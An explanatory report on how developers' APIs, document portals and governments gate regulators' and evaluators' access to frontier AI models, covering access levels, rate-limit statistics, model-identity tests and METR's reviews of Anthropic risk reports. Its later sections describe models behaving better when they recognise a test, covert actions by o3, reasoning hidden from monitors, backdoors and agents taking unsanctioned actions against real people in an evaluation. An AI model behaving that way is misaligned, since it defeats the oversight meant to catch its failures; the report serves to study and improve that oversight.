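# How intermediaries control overseers' access to AI model information

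## What overseers need to see and who stands in the way

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, could not examine Mythos 5.1, a new model from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from its pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Later that month, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the White House had asked Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped this request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

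Overseers are the bodies outside a developer's management that check its models: regulators, government testing institutes, auditors and independent researchers. They seldom hold a copy of the model or of the developer's records. Instead, they get information through an intermediary, such as the developer's own software interface or another government, and whoever controls that route can grant, narrow, delay or refuse access. That power is gatekeeping, whatever the motive. Most outside assessments still rest on public information and public products, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers. Developers that share non-public material usually do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

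### Weights, documents and logs

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them. Together with the architecture, the plan for how the numbers combine, they make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, watch its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples). Fine-tuning matters to an overseer because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it, and a short period of extra training can bring that knowledge out. No document can settle whether a model has a capability, because a developer may write in good faith that the capability is absent when its staff failed to elicit it.

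Documentation covers design choices, training procedures, summaries of the training data, internal test reports and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). An overseer can use it to learn things that nobody can learn from the weights, such as which topics the developer filtered out of the training data, what test score would have stopped a release, and who made the release decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the techniques that different types of access allow. It likewise finds that full access to a model's internals permits the strongest attacks on the model and the closest study of its mechanisms, but no check on the developer's methods, data or source code.

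Logs are the records that systems write as they run, such as events in a deployed product, transcripts of a test, or the computing time that each training run used. They give evidence of what happened, while documents describe what the developer planned or later wrote up. If a test report gives a model a low score on questions about pathogens, the transcripts show whether the model got the answers wrong, refused to give them, or failed because the test software broke. Computing records can also point to a training run that appears in no document. But an incomplete log can look much like a complete one, and Brundage and colleagues treat proving that nothing material is missing as a central difficulty of the most demanding audits.

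### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and added "outside-the-box" for material around the model. Brundage and colleagues don't use that last term, but their table of nearly forty access types covers the same ground in more detail, from queries sent to a model to attendance at company meetings. The entries that concern the model and its records fall into the four levels as follows.

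| Level | What the overseer gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, from the public version or one with fewer safeguards | Standard test sets; attacks written by hand |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each next word | Attacks steered by those probabilities; more precise estimates of ability |
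| White-box | Full access to weights, architecture and internal activity | Attacks computed from the model's internals; study of its mechanisms; free use of fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training details, source code, documentation, logs, internal test results | Checks on the developer's methods and data; better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An auditor can have a full set of documents without access to the weights, or access to the weights without the documents.

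Authors also define the levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, says white-box access typically excludes it. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as a white-box technique, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class it as grey-box in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Without an itemised list of the access given, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator who reports "grey-box access" could retrain the model or only saw some probabilities.

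Authors disagree less about how much access is enough than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, since it yields evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, because queries alone miss some kinds of failure.

### Overseers with powers and overseers with permission

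Few overseers can compel a developer to show them anything. The clearest exceptions are in the European Union, where the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A market surveillance authority in each member state enforces the rules for AI systems, the products that companies build on such models. The Act requires developers of the models with the most serious potential risks to test them for dangerous capabilities (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). A companion Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". That commitment does not give private evaluators or foreign institutes the powers of a regulator, and the Code does not define how much access is sufficient.

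Other overseers depend largely on developers' consent. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models under voluntary arrangements. It tested 30 models in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), also works through voluntary agreements. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could test Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

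Private third-party evaluators negotiate access with each company separately. METR measures the extent to which models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, focuses on auditing. Academic researchers without an agreement can use only the public product.

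A developer's consent can give overseers deep access, but only while it lasts. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. A year later, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

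Three kinds of intermediary stand between these overseers and the model:

- The developer's interface, usually an application programming interface (API), passes an evaluator's inputs to a model on the developer's servers and sends back the results. Studying a model through such a controlled channel, without receiving its weights, is structured access. The channel can be narrow or very wide. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" version, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy it.
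- The developer's portal or premises hold the material that an API does not carry. An auditor may read documents on a company laptop, or in a supervised room, and leave without a copy.
- Another government or agency can decide whether the developer may deal with the overseer at all. In June 2026, for instance, Washington imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models and so cut off foreign users.

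A single request may have to pass all three.

### One request, five stages

A request for model information goes through five stages: permission (whether the overseer may look), scope (what it may look at), delivery (how and when it gets access), verification (whether the material is genuine) and disclosure (who may be told). In a hypothetical example, a government institute hears that a developer will soon release a new model. It asks for a helpful-only version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and for the logs of the developer's own tests on biological weapons. The institute wants to know how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards, and whether the developer tested it thoroughly enough.

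The developer can grant or refuse a request for access, or leave it unanswered until launch day. It can also agree, only for its home government to tell it to wait. If the purpose of access is to influence the release, delay at the permission stage is nearly as bad as refusal. A later review may still find faults, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

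Even after permission comes through, the developer may offer the public version of the model instead of the helpful-only one, and a summary instead of the logs. These substitutions change what the institute can find out, even though they look minor. With the public version, a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge, and the institute cannot easily tell which. As for the logs, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three grades of disclosure about internal tests. The lowest consists of bare assertions, such as yes-or-no attestations. The middle grade adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and only the highest includes full reports and transcripts. METR once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation was useful, but it did not let METR judge how well OpenAI had tested.

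The institute holds out and gets both the model and the logs it asked for. It can query the model through an API, up to a cap, starting eight days before launch, and the logs arrive on the sixth day with passages blacked out. Eight days would be in line with recent practice. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They observe that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. With a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model until the version under test no longer resembles the one it releases. If the developer can read the institute's prompts, it also learns what the test contains and can prepare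 the next model for it.

The institute then has to check that it is testing the right model. It sends prompts to an address and trusts that the helpful-only model answers, but an engineer could have left a filter on or connected an older version by mistake. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the tested and released models, re-running a sample of the developer's tests, and drawing log entries at random. Most of these checks need more access than the institute has, so a narrow scope earlier on also weakens verification. At the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, which they regard as the highest reached in current practice, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value.

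Finally, the institute finds that the model does give real help with a weapon, and it wants to publish. Its agreement lets the developer review the draft for sensitive material. Removing a recipe is plainly right, but the same clause may also let the developer remove a sentence about how poorly it designed its own tests. The institute has a reason not to object, because it hopes to test the next model too. The public version may also omit what the institute asked for and never received. Readers then cannot distinguish a model that passed a hard test from one that passed an easy one, which is why Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access along with their results.

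### Why the gates exist

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information from overseers. A thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even without the weights, a skilled evaluator may be able to reconstruct parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. Documents on how a company selects and cleans its training data would be valuable to any competitor, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them.

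Logs of real use can contain what users typed, and privacy law limits who may see some datasets. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from certain technical information. Stan reported that a senior US official defended the request about AISI by saying that American systems should be secure before partners receive a new model.

An evaluator could also misuse the model or lose control of it. A helpful-only model would help a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack as readily as it helps an honest one with a test. Honest evaluators have accidents too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and its security team noticed the incident only when unusual data transfers out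 of its research systems began.

These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations. The closest example is the LLaMA leak, which happened after Meta had let the weights leave its control. The leak is a strong argument against giving out copies, but a much weaker one against showing an evaluator more of a model that stays on the developer's servers, or more documents in a supervised room.

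### Who chooses the evidence

The opposing worry is that the developer under examination decides what the examiner sees. It wants to launch its product, knows better than anyone where the weak points are, and can steer the result without lying. Developers run many models at once, including internal research versions, previews for partners and custom builds for particular clients. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit of the best-behaved model can still mislead about the company. Developers also have a stake in the rules of access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, though they have a stake too, since some of them work for organisations that carry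 out evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Boeing's staff judged the evidence as well as supplying it, whereas a developer that gives overseers a restricted API controls only the evidence. The case still shows that commercial pressure can reach people whose formal duty is to the overseer.

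An overseer can't tell from a refusal alone whether a developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result. Financial auditors count it against a client when the client withholds records without adequate justification, and Brundage and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI developers. The rule works less well when a government causes the refusal. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models. An overseer shut out in that way could hardly count the missing evidence against a developer that might have been willing to supply it.

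## Testing a model through the developer's interface

An overseer with permission to test a model usually does so through an API. The overseer's program sends a request containing a prompt, the name of a model and a few settings. The developer's servers check who is asking and how many requests that account has already made. They may add a system prompt (standing instructions written by the developer) and filter the text before it reaches the model. A second filter may screen the model's answer. The overseer then receives the resulting text, plus any other signals the developer has chosen to send with it.

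The developer therefore sets most of the conditions of the test. It decides which version of the model is served under a given name, which filters are on, how many requests an evaluator may send and what they cost. It also decides what information the API returns along with the model's text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI's API could return the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, while Anthropic's API returned none. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token.) The developer can also store every query, so AISI has raised the idea of non-logging guarantees, under which a company would keep no record of an evaluator's prompts.

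*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists safeguards and rate limits among the reasons outside researchers may fall behind a developer's own staff. Its author expected refusals to be a minor obstacle, but commenters disagreed. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their group's work. Another wrote that Apollo Research could not use Anthropic's Fable model without its strict filters on AI research and development, whereas OpenAI had given METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release. These remarks are informal, but they show how much testing conditions can differ between two evaluators and two models around the same time.

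### Structured access and the research API

In 2022 Toby Shevlane defined structured access as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The developer sets up technical and often bureaucratic controls to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. If the user is an overseer, the same controls restrict the person who is supposed to check the developer.

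Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what researchers would need from such an interface. They collected 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023, recorded how each team got access to the model it studied, and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six papers relied on an API alone, while 32 studied a model built by the team or its employer, 22 used models that anyone could download, and six combined several types of access. Five of the six API papers evaluated models' abilities or safety, and none tried to explain a model's inner workings. They began their search with the publications of five AI organisations, so their sample probably overstates how often researchers had access through their own team or employer. Only one of the 18 papers by academics came from a team with that kind of access.

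Seven interviewees, all academics, said access had shaped which projects they pursued. Eight complained that APIs gave them too little information about the model they were using. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never had that training.

Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API that would identify the exact model in use and keep old versions available. It would also show output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, and offer families of models that differ only in size or in one part of their training. More trusted researchers would get more sensitive access. Bucknall and Trager left out access to a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive and which researchers still had only immature methods for studying. They found that sending prompts and reading answers was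 enough for many evaluations at the time, though their interviewees doubted it would remain enough. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that prompt-and-answer access was already insufficient.

### What a clean test can prove

Testing a model only by sampling its answers can miss rare failures. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of some kind of request, for instance by giving usable instructions for a weapon. The chance that *n* independent queries produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an evaluator sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 queries without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the public then sends 100 million similar requests, the model could still produce 100,000 failures without exceeding that bound.

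Since the developer sets the rate limit, it also sets *n*. If it allows the institute from the earlier example 375 queries a day for the eight days before launch, the institute can run 3,000 queries, and a clean result can't lower the bound below 1 in 1,000. A bound of one in a million would take 3 million queries, or almost 22 years at the same pace. If the institute has ten kinds of harm to test, each gets 300 queries and a bound of 1 in 100. The limit restricts tests of agents even more, because one task can take many calls to the model. At 100 calls per task, 3,000 queries allow only 30 attempts, and 30 clean attempts show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%.

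Price can have the same effect as a cap. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments through an API became expensive when the results had to be statistically significant.

The bound also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what users will send, which they seldom are. Suppose that 2% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, such as very long conversations, and that the model fails on one in five of them. That would be 400,000 failures in 100 million requests, four times as many as the bound allowed. A larger test of the same kind would have missed them too. The 3/*n* bound also fails if the queries are slight rewordings of one another, since 3,000 versions of one question may reveal little more than the first few. And if the evaluator's grading catches only half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high.

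Someone who wants a weapon keeps trying requests until one works. Good evaluators imitate this by searching for failures instead of sending random requests. This finds more failures, but when evaluators find none, that result has no simple error bar because it depends on how good they were at searching. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues doubt that sampling alone can give high confidence.

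### What deeper access adds

Log-probabilities reduce the need for large samples. If a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times and otherwise refuses, an evaluator who draws 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing "Sure". With log-probabilities, a single request can reveal how likely "Sure" is, provided it is among the tokens the API reports. The first token doesn't determine what the rest of the answer will contain, but the evaluator can use its probability to choose which requests to investigate further.

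Fine-tuning shows how much training it takes to bring out a hidden ability. If a few hundred examples are enough, a user or thief who can retrain the model could bring it out too. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that customers may fine-tune themselves.

A helpful-only version lets the evaluator tell whether the public model is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer, and being able to turn filters on and off lets the evaluator measure each layer of protection. If the helpful-only model answers most questions about a pathogen and the public version answers almost none, the product's safety depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator should spend its remaining time attacking them. The model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer) also helps distinguish withholding from ignorance, since it can show that the model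 worked out a good answer but gave a poor one.

Some faults are hard to find without seeing the model's internal activity. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An evaluator with black-box access has to guess the trigger, and Charnock and colleagues expect this to stay very hard even with the full training data. An evaluator with white-box access can alter the model's activations directly and see whether dangerous behaviour emerges.

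AISI's stated needs fall in the middle of this range. It has asked for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the one the public will get, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and the results of the developer's own tests to help calibrate its own. It doesn't ask for activations or weights.

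Charnock and colleagues turned such lists into three access levels in January 2026:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text outputs, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, versions from during training, filters on or off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, the developer's assertions about its own tests, details of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
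| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Adds test methods, tool configurations and settings | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients (which show how each weight affects a result), custom fine-tuning methods and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

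Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than an ordinary customer gets, although its model access is still black-box. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice, from "best practice" for AL1 to "more innovative" for AL3, but they acknowledge that other readings are possible. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and they expect existing technical and legal safeguards to contain any that remain. They describe AL3 as experimental and know of no external evaluator that has tried white-box access on a closed model.

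### Models that recognise a test

Four months later, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with AVERI, argued that evaluators need white-box access now because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. The developers' own reports describe this in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, all of which speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test also invalidates the 3/*n* bound, because the test queries then never resemble real use, however many there are.

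In an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI, removing the passages in which the model o3 reasoned about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If a developer had set its limit at 20%, removing the passages would have changed o3's result from a pass to a fail. An ordinary API does not let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning in this way. The experiment did not require access to o3's activations, so a developer could let evaluators make these edits through an interface while keeping the model's internals hidden.

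Evaluators who read only a model's chain of thought would miss most signs of evaluation awareness, which is the case for giving them access to activations. Anthropic used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. A later Anthropic method, which translates activations into text, found such signs 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned being evaluated. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

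Based on the evidence, Apollo Research demands that evaluators be able to see a model's activations as well as its chain of thought, fine-tune the model, and test versions with fewer safeguards. It also demands that if a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, outsiders be able to do so too. Finally, it wants external evaluators to have whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the external evaluators don't need it.

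Apollo Research earns its income from testing for deception, so it would benefit from these rules. The evidence from activations also comes from a developer's own staff, and a probe may react to something that only resembles awareness. Apollo Research's advice to assume that evaluation awareness always materially affects a black-box result is stronger than the data support, since o3 still acted covertly in 13.2% of cases with its reasoning untouched. A black-box test can therefore still catch a bad model, though a good result has become much harder to trust. The demand for equal access seems the strongest of the three, because developers would have to share only methods they already consider worth using.

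### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Even an evaluator with deep access can't tell from the interface alone whether it has tested the model the public will use. The answers aren't enough to identify the model, because two models can give the same answer to a prompt and one model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

Mismatches can happen without any intent to mislead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, xAI's Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt three times, because of rogue employees or a faulty update. Testing the model before release could not have caught either problem.

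Statisticians can at least check whether two sets of answers seem to come from the same source. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the sources are identical, answers should resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them. The test computes

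distance = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

and compares the result with the distances that arise by chance when both sets come from the same model.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught a typical change about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The changes included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flagged endpoint doesn't prove deception, because the company may just have compressed the model. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one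 of the companies whose endpoints passed every test.

The method needs a trusted reference, and outsiders have no copy of a closed model to compare with. An overseer could instead use answers it collected before launch as the reference and repeat the same prompts on the public version. This works only if the two versions are meant to be identical and run with the same system prompt, filters and settings. If the overseer tested a helpful-only version, its answers should differ from the public model's, so finding a difference would not show whether the developer had kept its word. The test is also worse at telling closely related models apart. When Gao and colleagues compared text instead of tokens, as an auditor of a commercial API often must, they missed a swap between some Llama models about a quarter of the time.

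Log-probabilities make such checks far more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a model the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log-probabilities over time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. By their estimate, hourly checks on one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details.

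That last result matters most for an overseer, because a new set of chips can look like a new model. An overseer can use the statistics to detect a change, but only the provider knows what changed. Log-probabilities are also often unavailable. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

When an API returns only text, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect small changes in the model by using prompts on which it is almost exactly undecided between two possible first tokens. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If the model's scores for the two tokens are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the odds between them are e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*). When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, a shift of 0.01 in the difference between the scores changes the odds to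 e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. One of the tokens then almost never appears, so a handful of answers is enough to reveal the change.

This check costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed, and one provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one. However, Chauvin and colleagues found no suitable prompts for roughly a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a broader survey. The check also fails where an API hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token.

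Researchers who lack official access sometimes use unofficial resellers, which adds another intermediary. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers used in 187 academic papers, many by researchers in regions that the developers don't serve. Of 24 endpoints examined at three of the resellers, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. A safety finding obtained through a reseller may therefore describe the wrong model, though these results are not evidence about the developers' own interfaces. Passing the test doesn't rule out this problem, since Zhang and colleagues stress that a pass covers only the period in which they tested.

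A statistical check can give an overseer grounds to question a developer, but the overseer needs evidence from outside the interface to confirm which model is running, such as certification by secure hardware.

### Which access the risk of theft covers

Developers can reply that deeper access makes theft easier. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and safety implications" in 2023 when it withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training methods. The argument is strongest for raw activations and gradients. According to Bucknall and Trager, someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights without much difficulty. An interface that gives unrestricted access to this data may therefore let users copy the model.

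Fear of theft is a weaker reason to withhold log-probabilities from evaluators. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, but OpenAI's API already offered them to ordinary customers in 2025. A developer that sells them to the public can hardly justify refusing them to a vetted evaluator. Much the same is true of basic fine-tuning, which customers could buy for GPT-4o.

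The main risk of giving an evaluator helpful-only versions or switches for the filters is misuse, by the evaluator or by someone who steals its login, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. That risk calls for vetting evaluators, securing their accounts and logging what they do. But a developer that guarantees not to log an evaluator's prompts can't investigate misuse afterwards. An independent custodian could hold the logs instead and open them only after an incident.

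The risk of theft is a poor reason for a developer to refuse overseers stable model versions or a clear statement of which model is answering. Higher rate limits carry some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on a large collection of answers, but a contract and a generous cap would remove most of it.

An evaluator may be able to study even a model's activations without seeing the raw numbers, by sending a probe to the developer's servers and getting back only the result. In 2023, the researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager disagreed about whether such arrangements would work. One thought that outsiders could map a model's internal structure without seeing the values, while another expected any useful version to reveal the number and size of the model's components.

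## Documents and logs seen through the developer's portal or premises

Documents and logs can fill gaps left by testing through an API, but someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to select them first. Access routes differ in how much the reviewer can influence the selection and how easily omissions can be detected.

| Route | Who picks the material | How a reviewer could notice an omission |
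|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | The developer writes the text and chooses the cuts | Compare it with the unredacted text and look for unmarked cuts |
| Online document room | The developer uploads the files | Look for documents that other files cite but the room lacks |
| Supervised reading on site | The developer sets the dates and the subject; the reviewer can ask for more on the spot | Ask staff to run a search while the reviewer watches |
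| Written answers | The reviewer picks the questions, the developer the answers | Ask for the evidence behind an answer |
| Staff interviews | Whoever chooses the staff | Question people who have not seen the official answers |
| Log extracts | Whoever draws the sample or writes the search | Compare the number of records with an independent count, such as computing bills |

A document room is a password-protected website, often used in company takeovers, whose host can block downloads and record which files a visitor opens. The developer can also see from that record what the reviewer is looking into. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site reading by part of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This may exclude the colleague who would have spotted a gap. When METR began reviewing an Anthropic risk report in August 2025, only a small group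 of its staff could see the drafts, though the rest of its core staff gained access later.

### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it redacts. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It may cut text for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It discloses that each cut exists and tries to give a brief reason. External reviewers get a version with almost nothing removed, and they comment publicly on whether the cuts are reasonable.

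The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board, can each declare a report heavily redacted. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also authorised the trust to request a review on its own initiative. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and could object if the public version misled readers.

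A marked cut is the easiest omission to notice because readers can see where text is missing. A reviewer with both the redacted and unredacted versions can confirm that the developer marked every cut. But neither version includes what the developer's staff never wrote down. For this reason, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

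### What reviewers saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the most detailed public account of how an outsider can test such self-reporting. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy.

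METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. With such a checklist, a developer can leave something out only by making a false statement, which its employees may recognise. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and it sought interviews with people who had not yet seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. The method is sound, but the evidence from it is thin, because METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

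A follow-up question was more productive. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this mistake by reading the report more carefully, because Anthropic had not yet checked.

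Anthropic used estimates of effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms, to argue that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over an earlier model. METR could not directly verify these estimates, which were among the few redacted details it considered material to its assessment. The public therefore had to rely on METR, which in turn had to rely on Anthropic, for this part of the assessment. METR published its checklist but did not have permission to publish the answers.

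METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published some of another passage with little downside. METR judged that none of the five passages would have much improved the public's understanding of the risk.

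More troubling details emerged from Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from METR. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those environments, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they slightly raised METR's expectation that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each such detail in the report. METR also reworded one of its own minor criticisms to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. It told readers about the rewording and said that no major conclusion depended on the missing information.

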